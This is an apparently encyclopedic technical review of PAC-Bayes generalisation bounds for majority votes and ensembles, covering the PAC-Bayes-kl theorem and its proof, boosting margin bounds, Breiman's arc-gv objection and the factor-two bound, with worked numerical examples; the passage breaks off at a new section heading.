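# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds for majority votes and ensembles of classifiers, 1998 to 2026

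## Majority votes, randomised classifiers and the PAC-Bayes theorem

A majority vote is a classifier that combines the predictions of many other classifiers, called voters. Each voter has a weight, and the majority vote predicts the label with the largest total weight. Several standard machine learning methods produce majority votes. Random forests train many decision trees, each on a different random resample of the data, and combine their votes. Boosting trains its voters one after another, with more emphasis on the examples that earlier voters got wrong. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015) note in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* that a support vector machine is also a majority vote, because each training example in effect casts a weighted vote for its own label.

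PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistical learning theory, gives upper limits on the error of majority-vote classifiers on new data, using only quantities that can be computed from the training sample. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The limit holds with a probability that the user sets, say 95%, over the random draw of the sample, whatever process generates the data. "Bayes" refers to two weightings over the voters, a prior and a posterior. The theory dates from 1997 and 1998. Its basic theorem covers a randomised classifier that uses one voter at a time, and much of the work since then has tried to extend the guarantee to the majority vote without making the limit too loose to be useful.

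### Voters, votes and the error weight

A voter h is a function that maps an input x to a label. A weighting ρ gives each voter a non-negative weight ρ(h), and the weights sum to one. The majority vote MV_ρ predicts the label y for which the voters with h(x) = y have the largest total weight. The risk of a classifier is the probability that it errs on a new example from the same distribution as the training data, and its empirical risk is its error rate on the training data.

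Voting helps when the voters err on different inputs. If three equally weighted voters each have risk 0.3 and make independent errors, the vote errs when at least two of them err, which happens with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. With eleven such voters, the probability falls to 0.078. In the textbook *Machine Learning: The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2026) compares the effect to a consultation among medical experts and says that it requires the voters to do better than guessing and their errors to be uncorrelated.

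The vote has risk 0.216 when the second condition holds, but without it the risk depends on how the voters' errors overlap. If the three voters always err together, the vote has risk 0.3, the same as each voter. If each of the three possible pairs errs together on its own 15% of the examples, while the third voter is right, each voter still errs on 30% of the examples but the vote errs on 45%. If the voters err on separate 30% portions of the examples, the vote is always right.

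The error weight W, the total weight of the voters that are wrong on a given example, separates these cases. W has a distribution over examples, and the vote can err only where W is at least 1/2. With two labels, the vote always errs when W is above 1/2. Germain and colleagues count a tie as an error, and the calculations below use the same convention. With more labels, the vote can be right even when W is above 1/2, because the wrong votes may split. If 40% of the weight goes to the correct label and 30% to each of two wrong ones, W is 0.6 and the vote is still right. Many papers use the margin instead of W. In binary classification, the margin is the weight on the correct label minus the weight on the wrong one, or 1 − 2W.

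The Gibbs classifier uses the same weights differently. For each new example, it draws one voter at random, with probability ρ(h), and returns that voter's prediction. It can therefore give different answers for the same input, as Seeger (2002) notes in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*. Practitioners seldom want this. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, give the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient should get one reproducible answer. The Gibbs classifier matters because its risk is easy to analyse. The chance that the drawn voter is wrong on a given example is W, so the Gibbs risk is the mean of W over examples, which equals the ρ-weighted average of the voters' individual risks.

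A small example makes the difference concrete. Consider an ensemble for a two-label problem in which W takes three values:

| Share of examples | Error weight W | Margin 1 − 2W | Vote | Contribution to the Gibbs risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.8 | right | 0.080 |
| 15% | 0.4 | 0.2 | right | 0.060 |
| 5% | 0.7 | −0.4 | wrong | 0.035 |

The vote's risk is 0.05 and the Gibbs risk is 0.175. The ensemble could be ten equally weighted voters, of which one, four or seven are wrong depending on how hard the example is. Both numbers are true risks, which nobody observes in practice, so they have to be estimated or bounded from a sample.

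### Why the error on the training sample misleads

If a classifier is chosen before anyone looks at the sample, its error rate on the sample differs from its risk only by chance. A learning algorithm uses the sample to choose the classifier, so the error rate on the sample can be too low. Seldin compares this to selecting an archer for a competition by asking many archers for one trial shot each and picking the one with the best shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them is likely to hit the bull's eye by luck, be selected and then shoot poorly in the competition.

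If 1,000 classifiers label at random, each has risk 0.5 and labels all ten examples in a sample correctly with probability 1/1,024. The probability that at least one of them does so is about 62%, and in that case a learner who picks the best performer will report a training error of zero for a classifier that is no better than chance.

An ensemble method makes many choices of this kind, since it sets a weight for every voter, often after training the voters on the same data. A guarantee must include a penalty for these choices. In the older approach, the penalty depends on the richness of the whole set of candidates, measured for instance by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the candidates can label in every possible way. Seldin likens this to a buffet where guests pay at the entrance. PAC-Bayes bounds are like a bill at the exit, because their penalty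 depends on how much selection actually took place.

They measure it as follows. Before seeing the sample, the analyst fixes a prior π, a weighting of the candidate voters. After seeing it, the learner settles on a posterior ρ. The charge is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them:

KL(ρ‖π) = Σ_h ρ(h) ln[ρ(h)/π(h)]

The divergence is zero when ρ = π, which means that the learner took nothing from the sample. If π is uniform over m voters and ρ is uniform over k of them, it equals ln(m/k). Choosing a single voter out of 1,000 gives a divergence of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, while spreading the weight evenly over half of them gives only ln 2 ≈ 0.7. A learner that has no reason to prefer one voter to another therefore gets a tighter bound by keeping both. The names "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, but here they do not represent beliefs. The guarantee holds even when the prior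 is a poor guess, though the divergence is then larger and the bound looser.

### The theorem and what it gives

The theorem needs one more divergence, between two coin flips with biases q and p:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

This is zero when q = p and grows as p moves away from q. Now let the sample S consist of n examples drawn independently from one distribution, let R(h) be the risk of voter h and R̂(h) its empirical risk, and write R(ρ) and R̂(ρ) for their ρ-weighted averages, the true and the empirical Gibbs risk. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem then reads: for any prior π that does not depend on S and any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, for all posteriors ρ at once,

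kl(R̂(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

Every term in the inequality except R(ρ) can be computed. The upper bound on the Gibbs risk is the largest p for which kl(R̂(ρ)‖p) is at most the right-hand side. This p has no closed formula, but the divergence increases with p above R̂(ρ), so a simple numerical search finds it quickly.

Suppose that the ensemble of the example has an empirical Gibbs risk of 0.175 on n = 10,000 examples, that δ = 0.05, and that KL(ρ‖π) = 2, which is about its value when ρ gives equal weight to ten of 74 voters and π is uniform over all 74. Then ln(2√n/δ) = ln 4,000 ≈ 8.29, the right-hand side is 10.29/10,000 ≈ 0.00103, and the theorem gives an upper bound of about 0.193 on the Gibbs risk. Selecting the ten voters accounts for only a small part of the gap between the empirical risk and the bound, since the bound would still be 0.191 with KL = 0. With KL = 100 it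 would be 0.235.

### The proof

The argument is short, and each step explains a feature of the statement. It starts from a single voter h, fixed in advance. The number of its errors on the sample follows a binomial distribution, so that k errors have probability C(n,k) R(h)^k (1 − R(h))^(n−k), where C(n,k) counts the ways of choosing k examples out of n. Now consider the exponential moment, the expected value of exp[n kl(R̂(h)‖R(h))] over samples. When k errors occur, this exponential equals

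[(k/n)/R(h)]^k × [(1 − k/n)/(1 − R(h))]^(n−k)

When exp(n·kl(k/n, R(h))) is multiplied by the probability of k errors in n examples, the unknown risk R(h) cancels. Summing over k gives the sum of C(n,k)(k/n)^k(1 − k/n)^(n−k), which depends only on n. Each of its n + 1 terms is a binomial probability, so the sum is at most n + 1. Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004), used Stirling's formula to show that it is at most 2√n for n ≥ 8, and Germain and colleagues add that direct computation confirms this bound for smaller n.

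Next, average over the prior. Every voter has an exponential moment of at most 2√n, so the π-weighted average of these moments is at most 2√n too. Because π is the same for every sample, one may swap the two averages, over voters and over samples. Define

Z(S) = E_{h∼π} exp[n kl(R̂(h)‖R(h))]

which is one number for each sample. Its expected value is at most 2√n. Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, then gives Z(S) ≤ 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the only place where chance enters the proof.

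It remains to pass from π to whatever ρ the learner chose. For any function f of the voters and any two weightings, the change-of-measure inequality holds:

E_ρ[f(h)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[exp f(h)]

To derive it, we write f(h) as the logarithm of [ρ(h)/π(h)] × [π(h)/ρ(h)] × exp f(h) and average over ρ. The first factor contributes KL(ρ‖π). For the other two, Jensen's inequality moves the average inside the logarithm, where ρ(h) cancels and leaves the π-average of exp f(h). The resulting inequality is deterministic and holds for every ρ. With f(h) = n kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)), the last term becomes ln Z(S), which the previous step bounded by ln(2√n/δ). Since kl is convex, n kl(R̂(ρ)‖R(ρ)) is at most the ρ-average of n kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)), and dividing by n gives the theorem.

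The learner may choose ρ in any way, because change of measure gives a bound for every ρ in terms of the same quantity Z(S), which one application of Markov's inequality controls. The proof needs no union bound over candidates, so the theorem also covers infinite sets of voters. The prior π cannot depend on the sample, because the swap of averages used to bound the mean of Z(S) would fail if it did.

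The random guessers show what can go wrong when the prior depends on the same data as the bound. Suppose an analyst puts the whole prior π on the voter that did best on the ten examples and sets ρ = π. The divergence is then zero, and in the 62% of cases where some voter gets all ten right, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.38 on the risk of a classifier whose true risk is 0.5. The bound therefore fails more than half the time, when it should fail at most 5% of the time. If the prior is instead uniform over the 1,000 guessers and fixed beforehand, choosing the same voter gives a divergence of ln 1,000 and a limit of 0.69, which is correct but uninformative. An analyst may still learn a prior from data (an informed prior), provided that the bound uses other data.

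### Where the theorem comes from

These results appeared over seven years. *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) gave the first guarantee linking a Bayesian procedure to the PAC framework. According to Shawe-Taylor's slides *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, the guarantee depended on the volume of the largest sphere that fits inside the set of classifiers consistent with the training data, and on the dimension of the space.

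McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, replaced the geometry with an arbitrary prior. One result covered the choice of a single classifier from a countable list, at a cost of ln(1/π(h)). Another covered a random choice from a subset of the classifiers in proportion to their prior weights. The ten voters out of 74 are a case of the latter. In *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (2003), McAllester extended the guarantee to any posterior, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the price:

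R(ρ) ≤ R̂(ρ) + √([KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2]/(2n − 1))

Langford and Seeger proved the kl form in 2001, and Seeger gave a much simpler proof in 2002, with the term ln((n + 1)/δ). Maurer then bounded the exponential moment more tightly, which reduced this term to the present ln(2√n/δ). Alquier's survey, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), treats the result as central because many others follow from it. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) still starts from this inequality, and recovers a square-root form like McAllester's through Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)².

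On the running example the versions compare as follows.

| Version | Certified Gibbs risk |
|---|---|
| Square-root bound, McAllester 2003 | 0.203 |
| Square-root bound with ln(2√n/δ), via Pinsker's inequality | 0.198 |
| kl bound with ln((n + 1)/δ), Seeger 2002 | 0.196 |
| kl bound with ln(2√n/δ), Maurer 2004 | 0.193 |

The differences are modest at an empirical risk of 0.175 but become large when the voters are nearly perfect. With an empirical Gibbs risk of zero and everything else unchanged, the kl bound gives 0.001 and its Pinsker relaxation gives 0.023. In that regime the gap between the kl bound and the empirical risk shrinks like 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the relaxation.

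Maurer's change looks tiny in the bound, but it greatly reduces the failure probability. At n = 10,000, a bound that the earlier form in his paper gives with a failure probability of 1/100 holds with a failure probability below 1/10,000. This proof method leaves little room for further improvement, because the exponential moment is at least √n. Maurer argued from this that removing the √n term would take a completely different proof. Bounds without that term exist, but they multiply the divergence by a constant above one, and the divergence is usually the larger term in practice.

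### The mean of W and its tail

All of this concerns the Gibbs risk, the mean of W. The majority vote errs only where W is at least 1/2, so its risk is a tail probability, and the mean of W gives little information about that probability. In the running example, four fifths of the Gibbs risk (0.14 of 0.175) comes from examples that the vote gets right. The single wrong vote on the easy 80% of examples adds 0.08 to the Gibbs risk without causing the majority vote to err.

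Given only that the mean of W is 0.175, the vote's risk could be anything from 0 to 0.35. It is 0 if W is 0.175 on every example, and 0.35 if W is exactly 1/2 on 35% of the examples and zero on the rest. The upper limit follows from the general rule that the vote errs at most twice as often as the Gibbs classifier. Germain and colleagues describe an extreme case in which W is just below 1/2 on every example, so the Gibbs classifier is hardly better than a coin toss but the vote is perfect.

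The same problem arises when a learner chooses ρ by minimising a bound that holds for all ρ at once. McAllester proved that, for a finite set of voters, the minimiser of the square-root bound weights each voter in proportion to π(h) exp(−βR̂(h)) for some number β. Seldin derives weights of the same form from a relaxation of the kl bound, with β = λn for a λ that the learner tunes along with ρ. In the running example, the best λ is about 0.1, so β is about 1,000, and a voter whose training error is one percentage point higher than another's receives about 22,000 times less weight. The rule uses each voter's own error rate and ignores where the errors fall. It therefore gives almost no weight to a slightly weaker voter that errs on different examples, but keeps two near-copies of the best voter, even though a majority vote needs voters whose errors differ.

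Seeger noted that the voting classifier often performs better than the Gibbs classifier in practice, and called it an open problem to prove a bound for averaging classifiers as good as the one for Gibbs. McAllester ended his 2003 paper with the same problem. More than twenty years later, Bastian and colleagues still describe most PAC-Bayes analyses of the vote as bounds on surrogates, quantities that lie above the vote's risk and are easier to estimate. Some surrogates use only the mean of W, while others use its mean and variance, how often two voters err together, or how much of the sample lies close to the threshold.

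All of these bounds can be compared with a direct test. Suppose we fix the vote from the running example, then collect 10,000 new labelled examples and find that it errs on 5% of them. Because the vote was chosen before the new sample, the theorem applies with KL = 0 and gives an upper bound of 0.059 on its risk. This test uses 10,000 examples that could have gone into training. A bound computed on the data used to choose ρ does not need those extra examples, but it is looser.

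## 1998 to 2002: Margins and the first PAC-Bayes bounds for averaged classifiers

The first useful bounds for the majority vote itself came from efforts to explain why AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, often kept improving on new data after it had stopped making errors on the training data. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) reported a clear example in *Boosting the Margin*, from a benchmark with 26 classes. A single decision tree, trained with the standard algorithm C4.5, had a test error of 13.8%. AdaBoost reached zero training error after five trees, when its test error was 8.4%, and by the thousandth tree its test error had dropped to 3.1%. Bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample and gives every tree the same vote, had a test error of 6.6% with 1,000 trees.

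By then the boosted classifier contained more than two million tree nodes. An earlier bound by Freund and Schapire, who invented AdaBoost, added to the training error a penalty of order √(Td/n), where T is the number of voters, d is the VC dimension of the set they come from, and n is the number of training examples. The training error is zero with either five or 1,000 trees, but the penalty is 14 times larger with 1,000, so by this bound the larger ensemble should do worse.

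### Why AdaBoost keeps changing after its last training error

AdaBoost starts with the same weight on each of the n training examples. In round t it trains a voter h_t on the weighted examples and measures the voter's weighted error ε_t. The voter's share in the final vote is proportional to

α_t = ½ ln[(1 − ε_t)/ε_t]

so a voter with weighted error 0.4 gets α = 0.20 and one with weighted error 0.1 gets 1.10. The algorithm then multiplies the weight of every example that h_t got wrong by exp(α_t), multiplies the others by exp(−α_t), and rescales. Dividing the α's by their sum gives the weighting ρ.

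After each round, AdaBoost gives each example a weight proportional to exp(−A × margin), where A is the sum of the α's so far. It therefore gives the most weight to the examples with the smallest margins, whether or not the vote already classifies them correctly. With more than two labels, the margin is the weight on the correct label minus the largest weight on any single wrong label.

The margins in the benchmark experiment changed greatly while the training error stayed at zero. The share of training examples with a margin below 0.5 fell from 7.7% after five rounds to zero after 100. Boosting achieved this partly by reducing the margins of the easy examples. Up to half of the examples had a margin of 1 under bagging, but none came close to 1 under boosting.

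Schapire and colleagues proved that this is a general property of the algorithm. The fraction of training examples with margin at most θ is at most

Π_t 2√(ε_t^(1−θ) (1 − ε_t)^(1+θ))

For each example with a margin of at most θ, exp(A(θ − margin)) is at least 1, so its average over the sample is at least the fraction of such examples. This average equals the product above. If every voter has a weighted error of at most 0.4, each round multiplies the bound for θ = 0.05 by about 0.99, so after 500 rounds at most 0.6% of the examples can have a margin of 0.05 or less. In practice the weighted errors rise towards 1/2 as boosting continues, which weakens the guarantee.

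### The margin bound

What remains is to connect large training margins with low risk. Let H be the set from which the voters come, and suppose that it is finite. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, for every weighting ρ on H and every θ between 0 and 1,

R(MV_ρ) ≤ (fraction of the sample with margin ≤ θ) + O(√{[ln n · ln|H|/θ² + ln(1/δ)]/n})

The penalty does not depend on the number of voters, so at a given θ it is the same for five trees and a thousand trees from the same set H. The thousand trees have fewer small margins, so their bound is lower. For an infinite H with VC dimension d, the product ln n · ln|H| becomes d ln²(n/d).

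The proof uses the fact that a small random sample of voters can approximate a vote with large margins. We draw N voters independently from ρ and let g be their unweighted average. On any given example, the margin of g is an average of N independent values of +1 or −1, whose mean is the margin of the full vote. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of g exceeds the margin of the full vote by more than θ/2 with probability at most exp(−Nθ²/8).

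If the full vote errs, its margin is at most 0. Then either the margin of g is at most θ/2 or the poll has strayed by more than θ/2. Averaging over examples and polls gives

R(MV_ρ) ≤ P(margin of g ≤ θ/2) + exp(−Nθ²/8)

The next step relates the true frequency of small margins to their frequency in the sample. There are at most |H|^N possible polls, and the set of polls does not depend on the data. A poll's margin takes only N + 1 values, so only N + 1 thresholds matter. For one poll and one threshold, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the true frequency exceeds the sample frequency by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). A union bound sums these probabilities over all polls and thresholds.

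The last step goes back from g to the full vote on the sample, again at a cost of exp(−Nθ²/8). Giving each N its own share of δ, so that N may depend on the data, yields

R(MV_ρ) ≤ (fraction with margin ≤ θ) + 2 exp(−Nθ²/8) + √{ln[N(N + 1)²|H|^N/δ]/(2n)}

A larger poll approximates the vote better, but the union bound must then cover more polls. Schapire and colleagues set the poll size N to (4/θ²) ln(n/ln|H|), rounded up, which gives the theorem.

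With 100 voters, n = 10,000 and θ = 0.2, the quantity √(ln n · ln|H|/(θ²n)) is about 0.33, leaving out the constant in the O-notation. The explicit formula, with δ = 0.05, uses polls of 769 voters. Replacing the full vote with a poll adds 0.043 to the bound and the union bound adds 0.422, for a total of 0.465, so a vote whose training margins all exceed 0.2 would get a certified risk of 47%. Schapire and colleagues acknowledged that the bounds become meaningful only with tens of thousands of examples, and offered them as a qualitative explanation of the learning curves.

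The bound is somewhat tighter for the running example because most of its margins are large. Suppose the shares in the sample match those in the table and H consists of the 74 voters fixed in advance. With θ just below 0.2, the bound counts only the 5% of examples that the vote gets wrong, but the other terms add 0.45. With θ just below 0.8, it counts 20% of the examples and the other terms add only 0.13, giving a bound of 0.33, compared with the vote's true risk of 0.05.

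Without a condition on the margins, no bound of this kind could hold. Schapire and colleagues gave an example in which voting turns very simple voters into a classifier that can memorise any training set. The vote includes two voters for each of the n training examples. One predicts that example's label at its point and the opposite label everywhere else, and the other predicts that example's label everywhere. On every training example the correct label wins by two votes out of 2n, so the training error is zero and the margin is 1/n. On every other input the votes cancel. The margin bound does not falsely guarantee a low error here, because θ would have to be below 1/n, which is too small for the bound to be useful.

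### Breiman's objection

If large margins explain AdaBoost's success, an algorithm that produces larger margins should do better still. Leo Breiman, the statistician who had invented bagging, tested this. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, also proved a sharper bound for votes with no small margins. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *On the Margin Explanation of Boosting Algorithms* (2008), restate it with its constants. Let θ₀ be the smallest margin in the sample and let r = 32 ln(2|H|)/(nθ₀²). Then, provided that θ₀ > 4√(2/|H|) and r ≤ 2n, with probability at least 1 − δ,

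R(MV_ρ) ≤ r[ln(2n) + ln(1/r) + 1] + ln(|H|/δ)/n

The penalty in Breiman's bound is of order ln n · ln|H|/(θ₀²n), roughly the square of the penalty in the 1998 bound, so it is much smaller once both are small. Because of the constants, this advantage appears only with very large samples. For a million candidate voters and a smallest margin of 0.2, the explicit 1998 formula gives 0.095 at a million examples and Breiman's gives 0.23. At ten million examples Breiman's is lower, at 0.029 against 0.033. For 100 voters, the condition on θ₀ requires a smallest margin above 0.57.

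Only the smallest margin enters this bound, so Breiman designed an algorithm, arc-gv, to maximise that margin. Arc-gv runs like AdaBoost but subtracts ½ ln[(1 + m)/(1 − m)] from α_t, where m is the smallest margin of the vote so far. In Breiman's experiments, arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost across the whole distribution but almost always had a higher test error. He concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete.

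Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 500 rounds of boosting and, as Breiman had, pruned the trees to 16 leaves. The results below are averages over ten random splits of each dataset.

| Dataset | Tree depth, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Smallest margin, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Test error, AdaBoost / arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|
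| Breast cancer | 7.86 / 9.71 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 2.46% / 3.04% |
| Ionosphere | 7.23 / 8.89 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 3.46% / 7.69% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 7.41 / 7.47 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.96% / 1.76% |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.70 / 7.39 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 2.04% / 2.38% |
| Splice | 6.67 / 7.12 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 3.18% / 3.45% |

Breiman's result held, and Reyzin and Schapire attributed it to the depth of the trees. All trees had 16 leaves, but arc-gv grew deeper ones. Allowing greater depth enlarges the set H, and the bound depends on |H| as well as on the margins, so a higher test error does not contradict it. Individual arc-gv trees also had a larger gap between training and test error on all five datasets. The explanation is less convincing for the digits 1 and 7, where the trees differ in depth by less than 1% but the error nearly doubles.

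To remove the difference in depth, they then used decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. Arc-gv now had the larger smallest margin on only three of the five datasets. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five, by at most 0.7 percentage points, but its average margin was two to four times as large as arc-gv's. Reyzin and Schapire interpreted this as support for a theory based on the whole distribution of margins. Wang and colleagues found that reply insufficient because the average margin does not appear in the 1998 bound, and that bound is not uniformly sharper than Breiman's. They proved a bound that is uniformly sharper than Breiman's, which began a series of improved margin bounds. For finite H, the series ended when Larsen and Schalburg (2025) matched the known lower bound up to constants in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over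 Finite Hypothesis Sets*.

Breiman favoured a different explanation, that voting averages out the variance of unstable learners. This fits bagging better than boosting. On one of Breiman's artificial problems, Schapire and colleagues found that boosting cut the error of decision stumps from 40.6% to 12.2%, while the variance, by Breiman's definition, rose from 6.7% to 8.0%. Averaging also helps less than the variance theory predicts when the resamples are similar. In a problem with seven inputs, each an independent copy of the label with 10% noise, a vote of all seven errs about 0.3% of the time. With 500 training examples, bagging a learner that picks the best single input gave 5.6% error, because the learner kept picking the same few inputs, while boosting gave 0.6%.

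### A prior in place of the size of H

The 1998 bound charges ln|H| whatever the weights are. A vote concentrated on one lucky voter pays as much as a vote spread evenly over all of H, although choosing a single voter from a large set involves far more selection. In 2001 Langford, Seeger and Megiddo, in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, removed this defect by changing one step of the proof. For any prior π fixed before the sample, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ and all θ > 0,

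R(MV_ρ) ≤ (fraction with margin ≤ θ) + O(√{[KL(ρ‖π) ln n/θ² + ln n + ln(1/δ)]/n})

They kept the poll of N voters and replaced the union bound with McAllester's PAC-Bayes theorem. The objects under study are now polls, and a poll counts as wrong on an example if its margin there is at most θ/2. The prior over polls draws N voters independently from π, and the posterior draws them from ρ. Because the draws are independent, the divergence between these two distributions is exactly N · KL(ρ‖π), which takes the place of N ln|H|. The explicit bound is

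R(MV_ρ) ≤ (fraction with margin ≤ θ) + 2 exp(−Nθ²/8) + √{[N · KL(ρ‖π) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + 3 ln(N + 1) + 2]/(2n − 1)}

This was the first bound to link the PAC-Bayes divergence with the risk of the vote itself. When π is uniform over H, the divergence equals ln|H| minus the entropy of ρ, so it never exceeds ln|H|. The gain is small when the vote uses only a few of many candidates, as in a boosted ensemble of a few trees from a huge set. For ten equally weighted voters out of a million, the divergence is 11.5, compared with 13.8 for ln|H|. In the running example, where ten of 74 voters share the weight, the bound falls from 0.33 to 0.30. At θ just below 0.2, it falls from 0.50 to 0.37.

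Langford and colleagues illustrated the difference with an artificial problem containing 10,000 voters, each right with probability 0.75 independently of the others. An equal vote of all 10,000 is almost never wrong, and its margins are close to 0.5. But with ten training examples, about 560 voters get every example right by luck. A vote that puts all its weight on one of them has a margin of 1 on every training example and a true risk of 0.25. The 1998 bound is lower for that single voter than for the equal vote. The complexity term in the new bound is ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 for the single voter and zero for the equal vote.

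They ran AdaBoost on samples of 10 to 150 examples and compared it with a rule that weights all voters exponentially according to their training error. With few examples, AdaBoost put all its weight on one voter. Between 30 and 40 examples, when it was no longer likely that any voter was perfect, it began to spread its weight, and it ended with nearly equal weights on as many voters as it had rounds. The exponential rule kept the divergence low at every sample size. The comparison covered only the divergence, not test error, and the problem was built so that equal weights are best. On real data a uniform vote can be poor, and the bound then trades the divergence against the margins.

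### The factor-two bound

A much shorter route leads from PAC-Bayes theory to the vote. Where the vote errs, the voters that are wrong carry at least half of the weight, so W ≥ 1/2 and 2W ≥ 1. Where it is right, 2W is at least 0. On every example, then, the vote's error (1 or 0) is at most 2W, and averaging over examples gives

R(MV_ρ) ≤ 2 E[W] = 2R(ρ)

This is Markov's inequality applied to W at the threshold 1/2. It holds for any number of labels, because the vote cannot err when W is below 1/2. Langford and Shawe-Taylor called it a folk theorem in 2002. Later authors call it the first-order bound, because it uses only the first moment of W, its mean. Doubling any upper bound on the Gibbs risk gives an upper bound on the risk of the vote.

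In the running example, doubling the true Gibbs risk of 0.175 gives a bound of 0.35. Doubling the PAC-Bayes-kl bound of 0.193, which is computed from the sample, gives about 0.385. Sampling uncertainty accounts for only 0.035 of this, so collecting more data barely helps. As n grows, the bound approaches 0.35.

The result is far worse for boosting. In binary classification the mean of W is (1 − mean margin)/2, so the factor-two bound equals one minus the mean margin, before any allowance for sampling error. Reyzin and Schapire's results for AdaBoost with decision stumps show how uninformative this bound can be.

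| Dataset | Mean training margin | Twice the empirical Gibbs risk | Test error of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.043 |
| Ionosphere | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.096 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.011 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.063 |
| Splice | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.068 |

The voters' individual risks are high by design, because each new voter trains on reweighted examples. If the Gibbs risk is 0.45, the factor-two bound is at least 0.9 at any sample size. The margin bounds, by contrast, go to zero as n grows if all training margins exceed some fixed θ > 0, however small.

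Even with 16-leaf trees, which are much stronger voters, the average test error of the individual trees in Reyzin and Schapire's AdaBoost ensembles ranged from 5.6% to 27.7%, while the test error of the votes ranged from 1.0% to 3.5%. Minimising the factor-two bound is the same as minimising the Gibbs bound, so it does not account for diversity among the voters.

### Randomising over weight vectors

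The factor of two matters less if the randomised classifier is close to the vote. In 2002 Langford and Shawe-Taylor, in *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, built such a classifier by randomly drawing a whole vector of voting weights, which can be negative, instead of a single voter. They treated the voters' predictions on an input as a vector x of +1s and −1s, and the vote as the sign of w·x, where w is the vector of weights.

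The prior is a standard Gaussian over all weight vectors. The posterior is the same Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to w, but along w it keeps only the part beyond a chosen distance μ. Because the prior and posterior differ only along w, the divergence is ln[1/F̄(μ)], where F̄(μ) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds μ. For μ = 3 the divergence is 6.6, regardless of the number of voters.

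When the vote classifies a training example x correctly, the part of a drawn vector along w contributes at least μa towards the correct label, where a is the length of the component of x along w. The perpendicular part adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation b, the length of the rest of x. The draw therefore errs with probability at most F̄(μa/b), which is close to zero for examples with large margins because their a/b is large. Increasing μ lowers the error on the sample but raises the divergence, and the analyst may choose the best μ after seeing the data. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem then bounds the risk of the randomised classifier.

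Langford and Shawe-Taylor used the factor-two bound to get from the randomised classifier back to the original vote. The perpendicular noise is symmetric, so every draw has an equally likely mirror image, and at least one of the two agrees with w on any given example. The majority of all draws therefore predicts the same label as the original vote, whose risk is at most twice that of the randomised classifier.

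In the running example, the best μ is about 14 if all 74 voters are the components of x and every example that the vote gets wrong counts as a certain error. The certified risk is then 0.118 for the randomised classifier and 0.24 for the vote, compared with 0.385 for the vote from doubling the Gibbs bound. Both bounds on the vote include a factor of two, but the first is lower because a random weight vector usually votes as w does, while a single random voter is wrong on 10% of even the easiest examples.

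The factor of two also applies to the share of examples with small or negative margins, which loosens the bound when that share is large. Langford and Shawe-Taylor proved a second theorem for this case. It counts the margin errors only once, but its complexity term must cover a randomisation that rarely moves a margin by more than half the threshold. They noted that each bound is better in some range and expected that one theorem could cover both.

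Langford and Shawe-Taylor's bound has small constants for its time. For a margin γ with no margin errors, it limits the risk of the randomised classifier to about 9/(2γ²n) for large n. At γ = 0.25, the full bound drops below 1 at around 100 examples and below 0.5 at around 200. The limits for the vote are twice as large. With 200 examples and 100 equally weighted voters at the same margin, the 1998 bound is still about 2. Langford and Shawe-Taylor report that their bound improves on earlier ones for the same kind of margin by a factor of ln²n in the sample size, and that its constant is 9 or 18, where earlier work had 1,000 or left it unstated.

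Comparing this bound with the boosting bounds needs care, because they measure margins differently. Schapire and colleagues divide the vote by the sum of the weights, while Langford and Shawe-Taylor divide it by the Euclidean lengths of w and x. The two margins coincide if all m voters have equal weight. If only k of them share the weight, the Euclidean margin is smaller by a factor of √(k/m), which is 0.37 for ten voters out of 74 and 0.003 for ten out of a million. In the second case, a margin of 0.8 becomes 0.0025, and 9/(2γ²n) falls below 1 only at about 700,000 examples. The analyst cannot reduce m to the ten trees that boosting produced, because the prior must be fixed before seeing the sample and boosting used the sample to build the trees.

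## 2006 to 2017: Bounds that use disagreement among the voters

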